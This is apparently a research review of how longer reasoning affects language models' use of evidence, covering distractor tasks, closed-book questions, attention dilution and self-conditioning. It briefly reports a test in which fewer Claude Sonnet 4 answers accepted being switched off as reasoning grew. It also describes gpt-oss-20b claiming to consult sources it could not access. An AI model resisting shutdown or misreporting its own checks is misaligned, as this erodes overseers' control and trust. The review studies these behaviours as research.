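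Accuracy stayed near perfect when the distractors were on unrelated subjects, falling by at most about 2 points. Gema and colleagues tried philosophical remarks about how we perceive an apple, claims about cognitive biases, and statements that, for example, 90% of models agree with a user who prefers a total of 4. Even text that directly suggested a wrong answer had little effect, so the models seem to be vulnerable mainly to material that looks like part of a calculation.

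### Trivial questions that look like famous puzzles

In another version, Gema and colleagues made trivial questions look like famous paradoxes. One describes a room of *n* people in which there is a 50.7% chance that at least two share a birthday, and the model has to say how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. Models typically began by noting the resemblance to the birthday paradox, then tried to apply its complicated solution. Opus 4 and R1 became less accurate when the researchers requested more reasoning.

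Adding distractors tended to raise accuracy here, most of all for o3. Gema and colleagues suggest that the extra text made the paradox harder to recognize, so the model was more likely to notice the simple question at the end.

This task comes closest to a retreat to priors, because the model answers the question it has learned to expect instead of the one in the prompt. But the prior affects the answer as soon as the model recognizes the puzzle, so the model isn't gradually losing a question it had understood. Longer reasoning gives it more steps in which to carry out the wrong solution.

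### Predicting grades

Gema and colleagues also had models predict the grades of 500 students on a scale from 0 to 10. Each record listed the student's gender, stress level and daily hours of study, sleep, exercise and other activities. Of these, study time predicts grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4's reasoning budget grew, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its errors increased.

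When the researchers asked for more reasoning, four of the nine models got worse, one improved and four had no clear trend. When the models chose their own reasoning length, only Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini clearly got worse in their longer attempts.

One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4 and was physically active for 9. The student's actual grade was 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with a budget of 16,384. Its longest reasoning included the claim that the student must be exhausted from intensive training.

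The model's reasoning included the fact that the student's hours added up to exactly 24, but no conclusion from it. The hours in the paper's other sample records also add up to 24, so "physical activity" may just be whatever time was left over, in which case the student was probably not an athlete.

Neither explanation fully accounts for this failure. The number that misled the model came from the prompt, but the beliefs that studying helps and that tired students get worse grades both came from training. A striking but irrelevant detail led the model to replace a good prior with a worse one.

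When the prompt included worked examples with the records and grades of 8 or 16 other students, every model made better predictions, and o3-mini was the only one whose errors still increased with more reasoning. The models looked for similar students and based their predictions on those students' grades. They could therefore still use evidence during long reasoning when the prompt contained clearly useful evidence.

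The models also relied on examples that didn't apply. Gema and colleagues created groups of students in which more study went with lower grades within each group but higher grades overall. The typical error was 0.2 to 0.25 points when the examples came from the student's own group and 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from a different one. These errors stayed flat as the reasoning grew from 100 to 20,000 tokens. If longer reasoning had made the models rely less on the examples, the errors would probably have changed.

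### Logic puzzles

Asking for more reasoning on logic puzzles helped some models, but when they weren't asked, all of them did worse on their longer attempts. The wording of the request also mattered, since o3-mini became more accurate as its reasoning budget grew if told to use the whole budget, but less accurate if told it didn't have to.

The puzzles describe a row of people with different hobbies, sports and favorite drinks, and the model has to use dozens of clues to work out who is where. Gema and colleagues found that the model went through the clues systematically in its shortest attempts, while in its longest it tested one hypothesis after another and questioned its earlier deductions. They estimate that even the largest puzzles take only about 6,400 tokens to solve without backtracking.

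A model's prior beliefs can hardly explain these errors, because nothing in its training favors one arrangement of invented people over another. The model might lose track of a clue, but unfocused searching and reverse causation are enough to explain the errors without that.

### Ordinary tasks and later models

Gema and colleagues built these tasks because ordinary ones didn't show the effect. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on four sets of school arithmetic problems, one of which adds irrelevant sentences to the problems. Accuracy barely changed with reasoning length on any of the four sets. But the models used fewer than 1,000 tokens, less than they used on the counting questions, so accuracy could still fall with longer reasoning.

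Later work used more realistic distractors. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) supplemented 11 existing benchmarks with random documents, unrelated chat histories or passages written to resemble the question. They tested seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and gpt-oss-120b. When the added passages resembled the question, Gemini's score on a set of questions that require several documents fell from 84.0% to 33.0%.

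The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is less informative. It comes from an 8-billion-parameter model and uses a harmonic mean, which one very low score can pull down sharply. With an ordinary average, that model's drop is about 45%.

Lee and colleagues also report that, with distractors present, accuracy fell as models used more reasoning tokens. The distractors themselves may partly explain this. The more closely a distractor resembled the question, the longer the models reasoned and the less accurate they were, so accuracy would fall as reasoning length rose even if the extra reasoning did no harm.

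*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested whether models could ignore irrelevant instructions in their prompts. Thinking made Qwen3 models worse at this when they had up to about 32 billion parameters and used all of them for every token. It helped three Qwen3 models that use only some of their parameters for each token. One of those three has 30 billion parameters in total, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

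The point at which more reasoning starts to hurt also depends on how hard the problem is. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracked changes in models' answers and found that harm began at about 2,000 tokens on easy problems and 8,000 on hard ones. If length itself made models rely less on the evidence, we might expect the two points to be closer together. A simpler explanation is that a model can solve an easy problem quickly, and after that, changing its answer can only make it wrong.

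According to *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026), accuracy first rises with reasoning length, then falls as the model becomes unstable and repeats itself. A model stuck in a loop may give a wrong answer whatever evidence it has.

### Fixation or retreat to priors?

After long reasoning, a model can answer wrongly because it fixates on irrelevant parts of the prompt, or because it falls back on its priors and ignores relevant parts. These failures are nearly opposite, so making a model look back at its prompt more often could reduce its reliance on priors but worsen its fixation on irrelevant context.

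In an appendix, Gema and colleagues report some tasks that directly test whether models fall back on their priors. The tasks come from an older collection on which larger models tend to do worse than smaller ones. In one, the model must repeat an ungrammatical sentence without correcting it. In another, it must give a well-known phrase an unusual ending, and in a third, it must use a familiar symbol with a new meaning, such as π set to 462. If longer reasoning made models fall back on their priors, it should lower accuracy on all three.

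On these tasks, more reasoning generally helped the models follow the prompt when it conflicted with their expectations. On the ungrammatical sentences, Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini all improved with more reasoning. On the well-known phrases, o3 and o4-mini improved, while Sonnet 4 became less accurate when it began to reason but did not get worse as it reasoned longer. On the redefined symbols, Sonnet 4 improved and the other two stayed about the same. These prompts are short and their instructions are hard to overlook, so models might still follow their expectations over the text in a long document.

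Attention measurements also point to fixation. Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Thinking the counting questions from Gema and colleagues and found that it attended far more to the distractors when it answered incorrectly than when it answered correctly. The extra attention may be a result of the error, since a model that starts to multiply 13 by 2 has to look up the 13. Either way, the model was using information from its prompt when it made the error.

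In *The First Impression Problem*, Dang and colleagues (2026) describe how a prior and too much attention to the prompt can together lengthen reasoning. They define a model's first impression as the answer it gives without reasoning. In the 2025 version of the paper, two DeepSeek models reasoned 21% to 43% longer in the half of cases where the first impression conflicted most with their later reasoning. Planting a false impression changed the amount of redundant reasoning, and removing the question from the context reduced it. Dang and colleagues conclude that the first impression acts partly through excessive attention to the question. However, they measured extra length, which doesn't always lead to a wrong answer.

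Another way to look for priors is to check whether a model repeats the same mistake, since a strong prior should push repeated attempts toward the same wrong answer. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) sampled at least 30 answers to most questions and separated consistent errors from random scatter. On questions where models reasoned for longer, random scatter made up a larger share of the error. We would expect the opposite if priors were taking over, but this compares different questions, so difficulty could explain the result.

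### Questions with no evidence to lose

Closed-book questions, which a model must answer from memory, are a useful comparison because they include no document or image to drift from. If longer reasoning lowers accuracy on them, lost evidence can't be the cause.

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 models on three sets of factual questions. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". More thinking didn't reliably raise accuracy. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at high effort as at low effort, but its accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points on one set between low and medium effort, but didn't improve further at high effort. Gemini 2.5 gained more at first, mainly because very small budgets had cut its reasoning short.

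Several models gave more wrong answers as they reasoned longer. The share of SimpleQA questions that GPT-5 mini answered wrongly rose by over 15 points as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. The share rose by 25 points for gpt-oss-20b. In 95% of its new errors, gpt-oss-20b had declined to answer at the lower effort setting, so it was mostly guessing and rarely replacing right answers with wrong ones.

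Suppose a model at low effort answers 300 of 1,000 questions and gets 150 right. At high effort, it answers 500 and gets 160 right. Its accuracy on all 1,000 questions rises from 15% to 16%, but its wrong answers more than double, from 150 to 340. Whether that counts as harm depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

An example from gpt-oss-20b suggests how a model can grow more confident in a wrong guess as it reasons. When asked what year a researcher had received an honor, the model first wrote "maybe in 2005". It then mentioned checking a CV and a list on a website, although it had access to neither, and ended up "fairly sure" of the same wrong year. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because the model invents support for its earlier guess.

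They also found that the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. This is earlier, as they describe it, only as a share of the reasoning's length. If the reasoning grows from 500 to 4,000 tokens, the first appearance moves from about token 230 to about token 690. The model may therefore take longer to reach the guess at high effort, but it then writes much more about it.

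Zhao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why accuracy stays flat. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be worked out from the question. For these, reasoning only processes what the model already contains, so

$$I(A; \hat{A}) \le I(A; M).$$

Here $A$ is the right answer, $M$ is the trained model, $\hat{A}$ is the answer it gives after reasoning, and $I$ measures how much information one variable gives about another. Reasoning can still help a model recall a fact that is stored in it but that it can't produce immediately. If the fact isn't stored in the model, reasoning can't supply it. A document in the prompt can, so it would be a separate problem if the model stopped using the document as it reasoned.

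Other experiments also suggest that reasoning strengthens whatever a model already leans toward. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) compared a model's answers to paired versions of the same case. For each version, the model became more confident in the answer it was drifting toward as it reasoned. If the reasoning was biased, the two answers moved further apart.

In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to choose between an answer from partway through its reasoning and a different one it reached at the end. It chose the later answer more than 95% of the time, even though the researchers hid which was which and balanced the order in which the two were shown. It rarely chose the earlier answer even when that one was right. This may not reflect a preference for longer reasoning, since whatever led the model to the later answer the first time could easily do so again.

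If the same thing happened with a document in the prompt, it would look like drift even if the document's influence had not faded.

More reasoning doesn't always entrench a bias. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values skewed their answers. For Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning went with less bias on eight of nine estimation questions. The paper warns against attributing this to length, because certain first estimates seem to lead to both longer reasoning and less bias. Raising the effort setting also reduced bias on two other tasks, which is better evidence that reasoning helped. By contrast, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) varied the thinking budget to test whether more deliberation makes models less prone to cognitive biases, and its results did not support the idea.

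In one test, Gema and colleagues asked models how they would feel about being switched off, a question about attitudes that no supplied evidence can settle either. With more reasoning, the share of answers that accepted being switched off fell from 60% to 47% for Claude Sonnet 4 but rose from 72% to 76% for o3. Trends on most of the other 14 safety-related tests were flat or noisy.

### The position of an answer

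A model can also favor an option because of where it appears in a list. This preference has nothing to do with the evidence, so if it grew during reasoning, it could lower accuracy even if the model had no prior belief about the subject. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated this preference for four small models, with and without a request to explain their reasoning first. An estimate of zero means no preference, and the sign shows which position the model favors.

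| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.172 | 2.628 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.384 | 1.520 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.717 | 2.134 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 0.305 | −1.141 |

The preference grew stronger in all four models, and in Qwen3 it reversed. Reasoning generally made the models' choices more predictable, so a slight preference may have grown stronger along with their other tendencies. The experiment didn't vary the length of the reasoning.

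Researchers could test whether such a preference builds up during reasoning by repeating the early-answering test with the options in reverse order. If it does, reversing the order would change the choice more often after long stretches of reasoning than after short ones.

*Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) used early answering to measure the accuracy of five open models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose as the models received more of their reasoning. If a preference for certain positions also grew, it was too weak to cancel the benefit.

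In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur and colleagues (2026) showed models the answer choices without the question. Reasoning improved the models' guesses about half the time, but the length of the reasoning made little difference. So longer reasoning did not seem to make the models better at exploiting clues in the choices.

A document's position in the prompt can also affect accuracy. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) gave DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which are much larger and newer than the four models in the table, questions to answer using several documents. Their accuracy depended less on the position of the relevant document when they reasoned, so here reasoning helped them use evidence they might otherwise have missed.

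### Sorting the declines by cause

The table leaves out image questions, where accuracy sometimes peaks and then falls as reasoning gets longer. Lost evidence is a more plausible explanation for that pattern than for anything in the table.

| Task | What happened with more reasoning | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Counting with numerical or code distractors | Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to between 80% and 90% | Fixation on irrelevant context |
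| Existing benchmarks with added distractors | Accuracy fell | Fixation, although lookalike distractors also lengthen the reasoning |
| Prompts with irrelevant instructions | Some Qwen3 models got worse and others improved | Fixation in the models that got worse |
| Predicting grades without examples | Four of nine models got worse | Fixation on striking details, combined with a poor prior about what they mean |
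| Trivial questions that resemble famous paradoxes | Opus 4 and R1 got worse | A memorized solution that doesn't fit the question |
| Logic puzzles, with the model choosing the length | All nine models were less accurate in longer attempts | Unfocused searching, or attempts that ran long because they were failing |
| Closed-book questions | Several models gave more wrong answers, with little change in accuracy | More willingness to guess, and growing confidence in the guess |
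| Choosing between options in a list | Four small models favored one position more strongly | Unclear, possibly a slight preference that hardened |
| Reasoning extended to great length | Accuracy rose, then fell | Unstable and repetitive text |

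## Why would reasoning weaken the hold of the evidence?

Long reasoning could weaken the influence of the evidence for several reasons, each of which fits only some of the findings. Extra text dilutes attention to the evidence, but this can't explain why small models lose a fact after a short calculation. The findings better support another cause, which is that models build on mistakes already in their context. An image's influence also fades as a model reasons, but much of this may be harmless, because a model that has written down what it needs from the image no longer has to use it.

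### Dilution

An attention head gives every token in the context a score and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{z_k}}.$$

Here $z_j$ is the score of token $j$, $\alpha_j$ is its weight, and $N$ is the number of tokens.

In the earlier example with equal scores, an image of 1,000 tokens and a question of 50 gave the image 95% of the attention. After 4,000 tokens of reasoning, it gets 1,000/5,050, or 20%. To keep its 95%, every image token would need a higher score. If each score rises by $s$, the share stays the same when

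$$\frac{1000\,e^{s}}{1000\,e^{s} + 4050} = \frac{1000}{1050},$$

which gives $e^{s} = 81$ and $s = \ln 81 \approx 4.4$. The competing text has grown from 50 tokens to 4,050, so each image token has to count 81 times as much. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) gives the general rule that the score advantage must grow with the logarithm of the number of competing tokens. This growth is slow, since ten times as much text would call for only another 2.3 points.

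Real models may not follow this example, because their attention scores are far from equal. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) measured these scores in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the 1% to 2% of heads that find relevant passages. Tokens in the passage with the answer scored about 7 to 10 points higher than tokens in a repeated filler sentence, but only 2 to 3 points higher than tokens in passages on the same subject that didn't contain the answer. On average, a token of related text received about 340 times as much attention as a token of filler.

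The content of a model's reasoning can therefore matter more than its length. Suppose the answer is in a 100-token passage and the context also contains 4,000 tokens of other text. The passage keeps 99% of the attention if the other text scores 8 points lower, but only 23% if it scores 2.5 points lower. Reasoning is usually about the question, so it probably resembles related text more than filler.

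Reasoning can also restate the evidence, which works against dilution. *LongGuard* (2026) found that models that screen text for unsafe content attended less to an unsafe passage as the surrounding text grew. But when the passage was repeated, it got more attention in a text of 32,000 tokens than in one of 250.

The design of the model matters too. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failed searches through very large document collections to dilution. One fix it considers is multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with $\log N$, so that the best match stands out more as the context grows.

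Once other text has buried the evidence, more reasoning may not recover it. Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, show that if $m$ other tokens score within $\Delta$ points of the one relevant token, that token's weight is at most

$$\frac{1}{1 + m e^{-\Delta}}.$$

The attention weight on the relevant token limits how much a new reasoning token can take from it. A long chain in which every token attends weakly to the evidence therefore adds little information from it. The proof covers only a single layer of attention. It also leaves an exception, because one reasoning token that attends strongly to the evidence can pass it on to the rest.

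Bansal and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on finding one bug in up to 10,000 lines of code, or one error in a log of up to 500 bank transactions. Thinking helped when the input was short, but the benefit shrank as the input grew, until thinking did about as well as answering directly. These results show that thinking can fail to overcome dilution by a long input, but not that thinking itself does harm. If it did, the models should have scored lower with thinking than without it, unless the benefits of thinking hid the loss.

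Dilution certainly happens, and according to *Look at Where You Think*, it accounts for most of the fall in attention to images. But it doesn't explain some of the losses in accuracy. In the lookup test, accuracy fell by over 30 points when reasoning lengthened the context by at most 6%. Du and colleagues found that filler lowered accuracy even when the models couldn't attend to it. Blocked tokens take no attention, so the added distance must have caused that loss in some other way.

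### Competition from the model's own text

Whitecross and Rahimi suggest that related text in a model's own reasoning interferes with copying a value from its context. Unlike dilution, this interference depends on how closely the other text resembles what the model has to retrieve.

Gao and colleagues separated the effect of related passages from that of context length by replacing filler with related passages while keeping the length fixed. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 128,000 tokens of context, replacing the first tenth of the filler caused 58% as much damage as replacing all of it. If reasoning has the same effect, a short stretch of it could cause most of the damage.

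The lookup test suggests a plausible mechanism. In one example, the key 2880 appears once in the table, but the model's own working may repeat it several more times, each time followed by something other than the value. Those repetitions could match the key as well as the table entry does, which would explain a large loss after a few hundred tokens.

The evidence for this is indirect. Gao and colleagues put Wikipedia passages in the prompt and didn't test a model's own reasoning. One of Whitecross and Rahimi's examples also fits the idea poorly. Qwen3-8B wrote a long list of keys and gave the wrong string, but it gave the same wrong string in a follow-up test that probably removed the list, so the list may not have caused the error.

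The filler control described earlier would be a better test. If the model recovered most of its accuracy when filler replaced everything in its working except the key, interference would be a more likely cause than added length.

### Building on earlier mistakes

When a model misreads the evidence, the mistake becomes part of the context for every later step. Suppose a bar in a chart reaches 60 and the model writes that it reaches 40. In later steps, the model can take 60 from the image or 40 from its own text, and the text is often easier to use. Researchers call this self-conditioning.

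*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found the effect in long series of simple steps, where models made more errors when the context contained their own earlier errors. Asking the models to check their work didn't fully solve the problem. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped Gemma 3 12B a lot, but this also shortened the context and so reduced dilution.

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of errors on harder problems. The researchers chose problems that good open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Eight open reasoning models then attempted each problem 16 times, either with nothing else in the prompt or with one or two wrong solutions from the failed attempts. Three commercial models did the same, but only on competition math problems. Prompts with wrong solutions included an instruction to check each one before writing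 a new solution. The table shows five open models' accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle.

| Model | GPQA: no wrong solution → one → two | Game of 24: no wrong solution → one → two |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 58.2% → 35.7% → 31.9% | 77.3% → 56.9% → 57.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 47.0% → 16.9% → 13.2% | 78.3% → 41.6% → 39.3% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B | 66.8% → 49.4% → 37.2% | 79.5% → 56.7% → 51.5% |
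| Qwen3-32B | 57.6% → 34.2% → 23.3% | 78.5% → 43.4% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% → 27.1% → 20.5% | 76.3% → 32.9% → 23.3% |

The extra text alone doesn't explain these losses, because correct solutions in the prompt generally raised accuracy. Stronger models lost less accuracy. With one wrong solution in the prompt, GPT-5 lost at most about 6 points on four small sets of competition math problems, and it gained a point on one of them. But the wrong solutions came from weaker models, so GPT-5 may have spotted their mistakes more easily than it would its own.

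Cheng and colleagues used the Game of 24 to check whether models copied the structure of a wrong solution. In this game, a player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24, so each attempt can be drawn as a tree. They measured the distance between two attempts by counting the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. The models' attempts were closer to a wrong solution when they had read it first than when they had not.

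Accuracy stayed well below normal on most of the tests even when the models were told that the solution in the prompt was wrong and not to copy its answer. Judging the solution wrong themselves didn't always help either. On 21 problems from a 2025 math competition, gpt-oss-20b got 59% right with no wrong solution in the prompt, but 34% when it had read one and correctly judged it wrong. The 34% covers only attempts in which the model made that judgment, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. The Nemotron models did better after correctly judging a solution wrong, and sometimes beat their normal scores.

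These experiments put another model's finished solution in the prompt, and Cheng and colleagues leave errors within a single chain of thought to future work. The closest evidence on single chains comes from Feng and colleagues, who found that deleting a failed branch helped a model succeed. For images, the closest evidence comes from Lyu and colleagues, who found that models often accepted a planted false sentence about a picture. Self-conditioning is consistent with both results, but it fits the lookup test badly because the models there had usually calculated the right key and had no earlier mistake to build on.

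There is also evidence that reasoning can protect against self-conditioning. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes experiments in which Qwen3 models repeatedly looked up numbers and added them to a running total. Past errors led to new ones at every size from 4 to 32 billion parameters, but turning on thinking removed the effect. The tasks may explain the difference. A model can easily redo a lookup and an addition, but a wrong solution to a hard problem may suggest an approach that the model has trouble replacing.

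### Training that rewards only the final answer

A model may stop using the evidence because its training gave it little reason to look again. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, often 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every token in the attempt then gets the same credit:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)},$$

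where $G$ is the number of attempts. If four of eight attempts are right, every token in those four gets +1 and every token in the others gets −1, whether or not the attempt included a second look at the picture.

Such training encourages a second look only if attempts that include one succeed more often. A second look may seldom help on math problems with clear diagrams. If it corrects one attempt in 100, most groups of eight attempts will contain no such correction. It might correct many more attempts on cluttered photographs, but a model trained mainly on math would have few chances to learn that.

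Jin and colleagues use this emphasis on math to explain why five open reasoning models were, on average, only slightly better than the models they came from. A commercial model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, improved on a wide range of tasks, but Google hasn't published enough about its training to show that a broader mix of problems caused the improvement.

*Learning Adaptive Reasoning Paths for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Huang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) compares the standard and thinking versions of Qwen3-VL. The table gives each version's scores on MathVista and on two tests of reading text in images.

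| Size (parameters) | MathVista, standard → thinking | OCRBench, standard → thinking | TextVQA, standard → thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 27.2 → 32.8 | 82.8 → 78.3 | 77.1 → 73.2 |
| 4 billion | 37.9 → 45.8 | 84.8 → 81.3 | 76.3 → 77.5 |
| 8 billion | 45.6 → 51.3 | 83.5 → 81.9 | 79.8 → 79.8 |

The thinking versions did better at math and mostly worse at reading text, as the training explanation predicts. But they wrote about ten times as much on the reading tests, so the longer reasoning could have caused the losses. The losses were also small for the largest model.

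Changing the reward is a more direct test. In *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning*, Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct averaged 40.8% on six benchmarks after ordinary GRPO training. A modified method averaged 41.5% without an added reward for tokens whose probabilities changed when the model couldn't use the image, and 43.0% with it, so the reward itself added about 1.5 points. Ordinary training had therefore not taught the model to depend on the image as much as was useful. Making the reward ten times larger caused training to collapse, so more dependence on the image isn't always better.

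Some weakness at visual steps doesn't come from long reasoning. Jin and colleagues split math and logic problems into questions about the picture and questions about calculations that didn't need it. Models scored about 20 points lower on the visual questions, even though each was only one step of the original problem. Training could cause this gap too, but the model would then be poor at reading pictures from the start, so the gap could appear even if its grounding didn't weaken as it reasoned.

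### Writing the evidence down

The image's influence can also fade because the model has already copied what it needs into its reasoning. Once it has written that two angles of a triangle are 40 and 60 degrees, it can work out that the third is 80 without the diagram. In the notation used earlier, with question $q$, image $v$, chain of thought $c$ and answer $a$,

$$p(a \mid c, q, v) = p(a \mid c, q).$$

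The answer is then conditionally independent of the image, meaning that the image adds no information about the answer once the question and the reasoning chain are known.

It matters whether $a$ stands for the right answer or the model's answer. If the equation holds for the right answer, the notes contain everything the model needs, and ignoring the image does no harm. If it holds only for the model's answer, the model is ignoring an image that could still correct it. For example, if the model misread the second angle as 50 degrees, it will answer 90 whatever the diagram shows, although looking again would give the correct answer, 80. An evidence-swap test with fixed text could give the same result in both cases.

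In April 2026, Huang and colleagues reported testing whether a model's description of an image can replace the image. They had Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking describe what was relevant to a question in each image, without drawing conclusions or giving an answer. They then asked the model to answer from the description alone, without reasoning. It got 36.7% of 1,000 questions right, compared with 32.1% when it had the image but had to answer at once. For at least some questions, then, the description worked about as well as the image.

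These figures don't show how often a description contained everything the model needed. The model might have answered more questions if it could have reasoned from its description, so 36.7% could be too low. It could also be too high, because some questions barely need an image. One of the paper's examples asks what "these animals" traditionally play with that comes in a ball and is used to make clothes. Many people would guess yarn without seeing the cat. Asking the model the same questions without an image or a description would show how much of the score came from such guesses.

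The model also wrote these descriptions on request, and ordinary reasoning may leave out more. But in Sun and colleagues' test, which used ordinary reasoning, removing the image halfway through lowered the score by only 2.2 points. That fits the idea that the model had already written down most of what it needed.

A result in *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* suggests that the fading isn't always harmless. Across 500 problems, hiding the image affected the late tokens of correct chains more than those of incorrect ones. If the fading happened only because the model's notes were complete, we would expect correct chains to depend on the image less than incorrect ones. Harder problems might produce both wrong answers and long stretches of text that don't involve the image, so the comparison doesn't prove that the fading caused the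 errors. Attention to the image fell similarly in both groups, which is further evidence that dilution alone does little harm.

### Telling the causes apart

Several of these causes can operate in the same chain of thought, but they make different predictions.

| Cause | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Any added text that the model can attend to weakens the evidence, and restating the evidence helps | Filler of the same length does no harm |
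| Interference | Text that resembles the evidence does the most harm, especially to exact copying | Related and unrelated text do equal harm |
| Self-conditioning | Errors multiply after a misreading, while chains with correct notes stay accurate | Accuracy falls just as fast when the notes are correct |
| Training | Models with different training use the evidence differently even when the text is the same | A reasoning model and its base model respond equally to the evidence |
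| Writing the evidence down | The image matters less once the notes are complete, but the model uses it again when they lack something | The model ignores the image even when the notes lack the fact it needs |

Two existing results fit poorly with dilution. In Lyu and colleagues' experiment, models that accepted a false sentence still attended to the object it described, which suggests self-conditioning rather than dilution. In Jiang and colleagues' test with pairs of pictures, changing a picture affected the answer as much late in the reasoning as early on. If dilution had seriously weakened the image's influence, the late change should have had a smaller effect.

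A single experiment could test most of the explanations in the table. Researchers would take a model's chain of thought about a picture and edit it so that it states a particular fact correctly, misstates it or leaves it out. They would then lengthen each version with either filler or ordinary reasoning and ask the model about the fact. If the model could no longer find the omitted fact in the picture after filler, the added length would be the cause. If it failed only after ordinary reasoning, interference would be more likely. If it found the fact in the picture when the chain of thought omitted it, but repeated the error when the chain of thought misstated it, that would show self-conditioning.

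To test the effect of training, researchers could give the same saved text to a reasoning model and its base model, then swap the image. If the reasoning model responded less to the swap, its training would be a likely cause, though the base model might also respond differently because the text is unfamiliar. Repeating the test with the swap after 100 and 4,000 tokens would show whether the gap between the models grows. A constant gap would mean that training had weakened the model's grounding from the start, while a growing gap would mean that training had made it more prone to drift.

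## What keeps long reasoning tied to the evidence?

Several training methods reward a model for using an image, or for quoting a document, as it reasons. They make small open models a few points more accurate than ordinary reinforcement learning does, and much more accurate at exact lookups. Showing a model the image again partway through its reasoning also helps slightly. But these gains don't necessarily show that long reasoning had drawn the models away from the evidence. In one test, showing a random part of the image helped as much as showing the relevant part, and two of the training methods helped about as much with short reasoning as with long.

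### Showing the image again

Tian and colleagues also tested whether their two ways of restoring attention to an image made answers more accurate. Visual replay, which shows the model a lower-resolution copy of the image in a new user message, raised average accuracy by about 1.5 points. The focus prompt only adds to the model's own text a sentence about looking back at the image.

In tests of two models, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, on four benchmarks, the focus prompt added about 0.6 points and replay added about 1.4. Replay helped roughly twice as much on MMStar and HallusionBench, which depend on visual detail, as on two sets of math problems.

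Tian and colleagues conclude that visual forgetting is what limits these models. But replaying the image also interrupts the reasoning, and a new message containing the image may prompt the model to check its work. The focus prompt shows the model nothing new, yet it produced nearly half the gain. To show that the gain comes from restoring the image, researchers have to insert something else at the same point and compare the results.

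Jiang and colleagues made this comparison on V\*Bench, where a random wrong part of the photograph helped about as much as the relevant part. Across 125 questions, the log probability of the right answer was 0.01 lower with the relevant part than with the wrong part (95% interval for the difference, −0.08 to 0.05). Even at the upper end of that interval, the relevant part would make the right answer only about 5% more probable than the wrong part would.

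On questions about 3D scenes, inserting the right scene worked better than inserting a similar wrong one, but a copy of the right scene with its patches shuffled worked about as well as the intact version. Shuffling destroys most of the layout that these questions are about, so the model may have used the insert only as a rough reminder.

In another test, Jiang and colleagues collected 71 late points in the reasoning at which a model was wrong about how two pictures were related. They then inserted different material and counted how many answers became right.

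| Inserted material | Answers corrected (of 71) |
|---|---|
| The correct relation | 41 |
| A blank block | 38 |
| Another question's relation | 35 |
| A list of the objects | 34 |
| The wrong relation | 25 |

The blank block fixed nearly as many answers as the correct relation did. All 71 answers were wrong to begin with, so almost any disturbance would fix some of them. The content still had an effect, since the correct relation raised the probability of the right answer far more than the blank block did, but this mostly doesn't show up in the counts.

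A gain from replay therefore shows that an interruption can help, but it doesn't show that the model had forgotten the image. Replay with a blank or unrelated image would be a useful control for Tian and colleagues' result.

The content clearly mattered in one case, when Jiang and colleagues gave the model a close-up before it began to reason. A sharp new close-up of the relevant region worked better than a wrong region, a shuffled one or a blank. It also worked better than repeating what the model had already stored about the same region, with 71.7% of answers right compared with 62.3%. The close-up supplied detail the model had never had, so it made up for a poor first look rather than for forgetting.

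### Letting the model ask for another look

Jiang and colleagues built ReMAP, a method that lets a model retrieve more visual information as it reasons. The model starts with a coarse version of each image and can trigger a retrieval by writing a special token. One kind of retrieval returns a summary of all the images and how they relate, prepared before the reasoning began. The other returns a close-up. To produce the close-up, the system uses the model's current reasoning to choose up to three images and a region in each, encodes those regions again from the original pixels, and compresses the result into a few dozen tokens.

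To teach the model when to ask, Jiang and colleagues branch its reasoning during training. From the same point, some attempts request another look and others continue without one. The value of a request is

$$\Delta = R - B,$$

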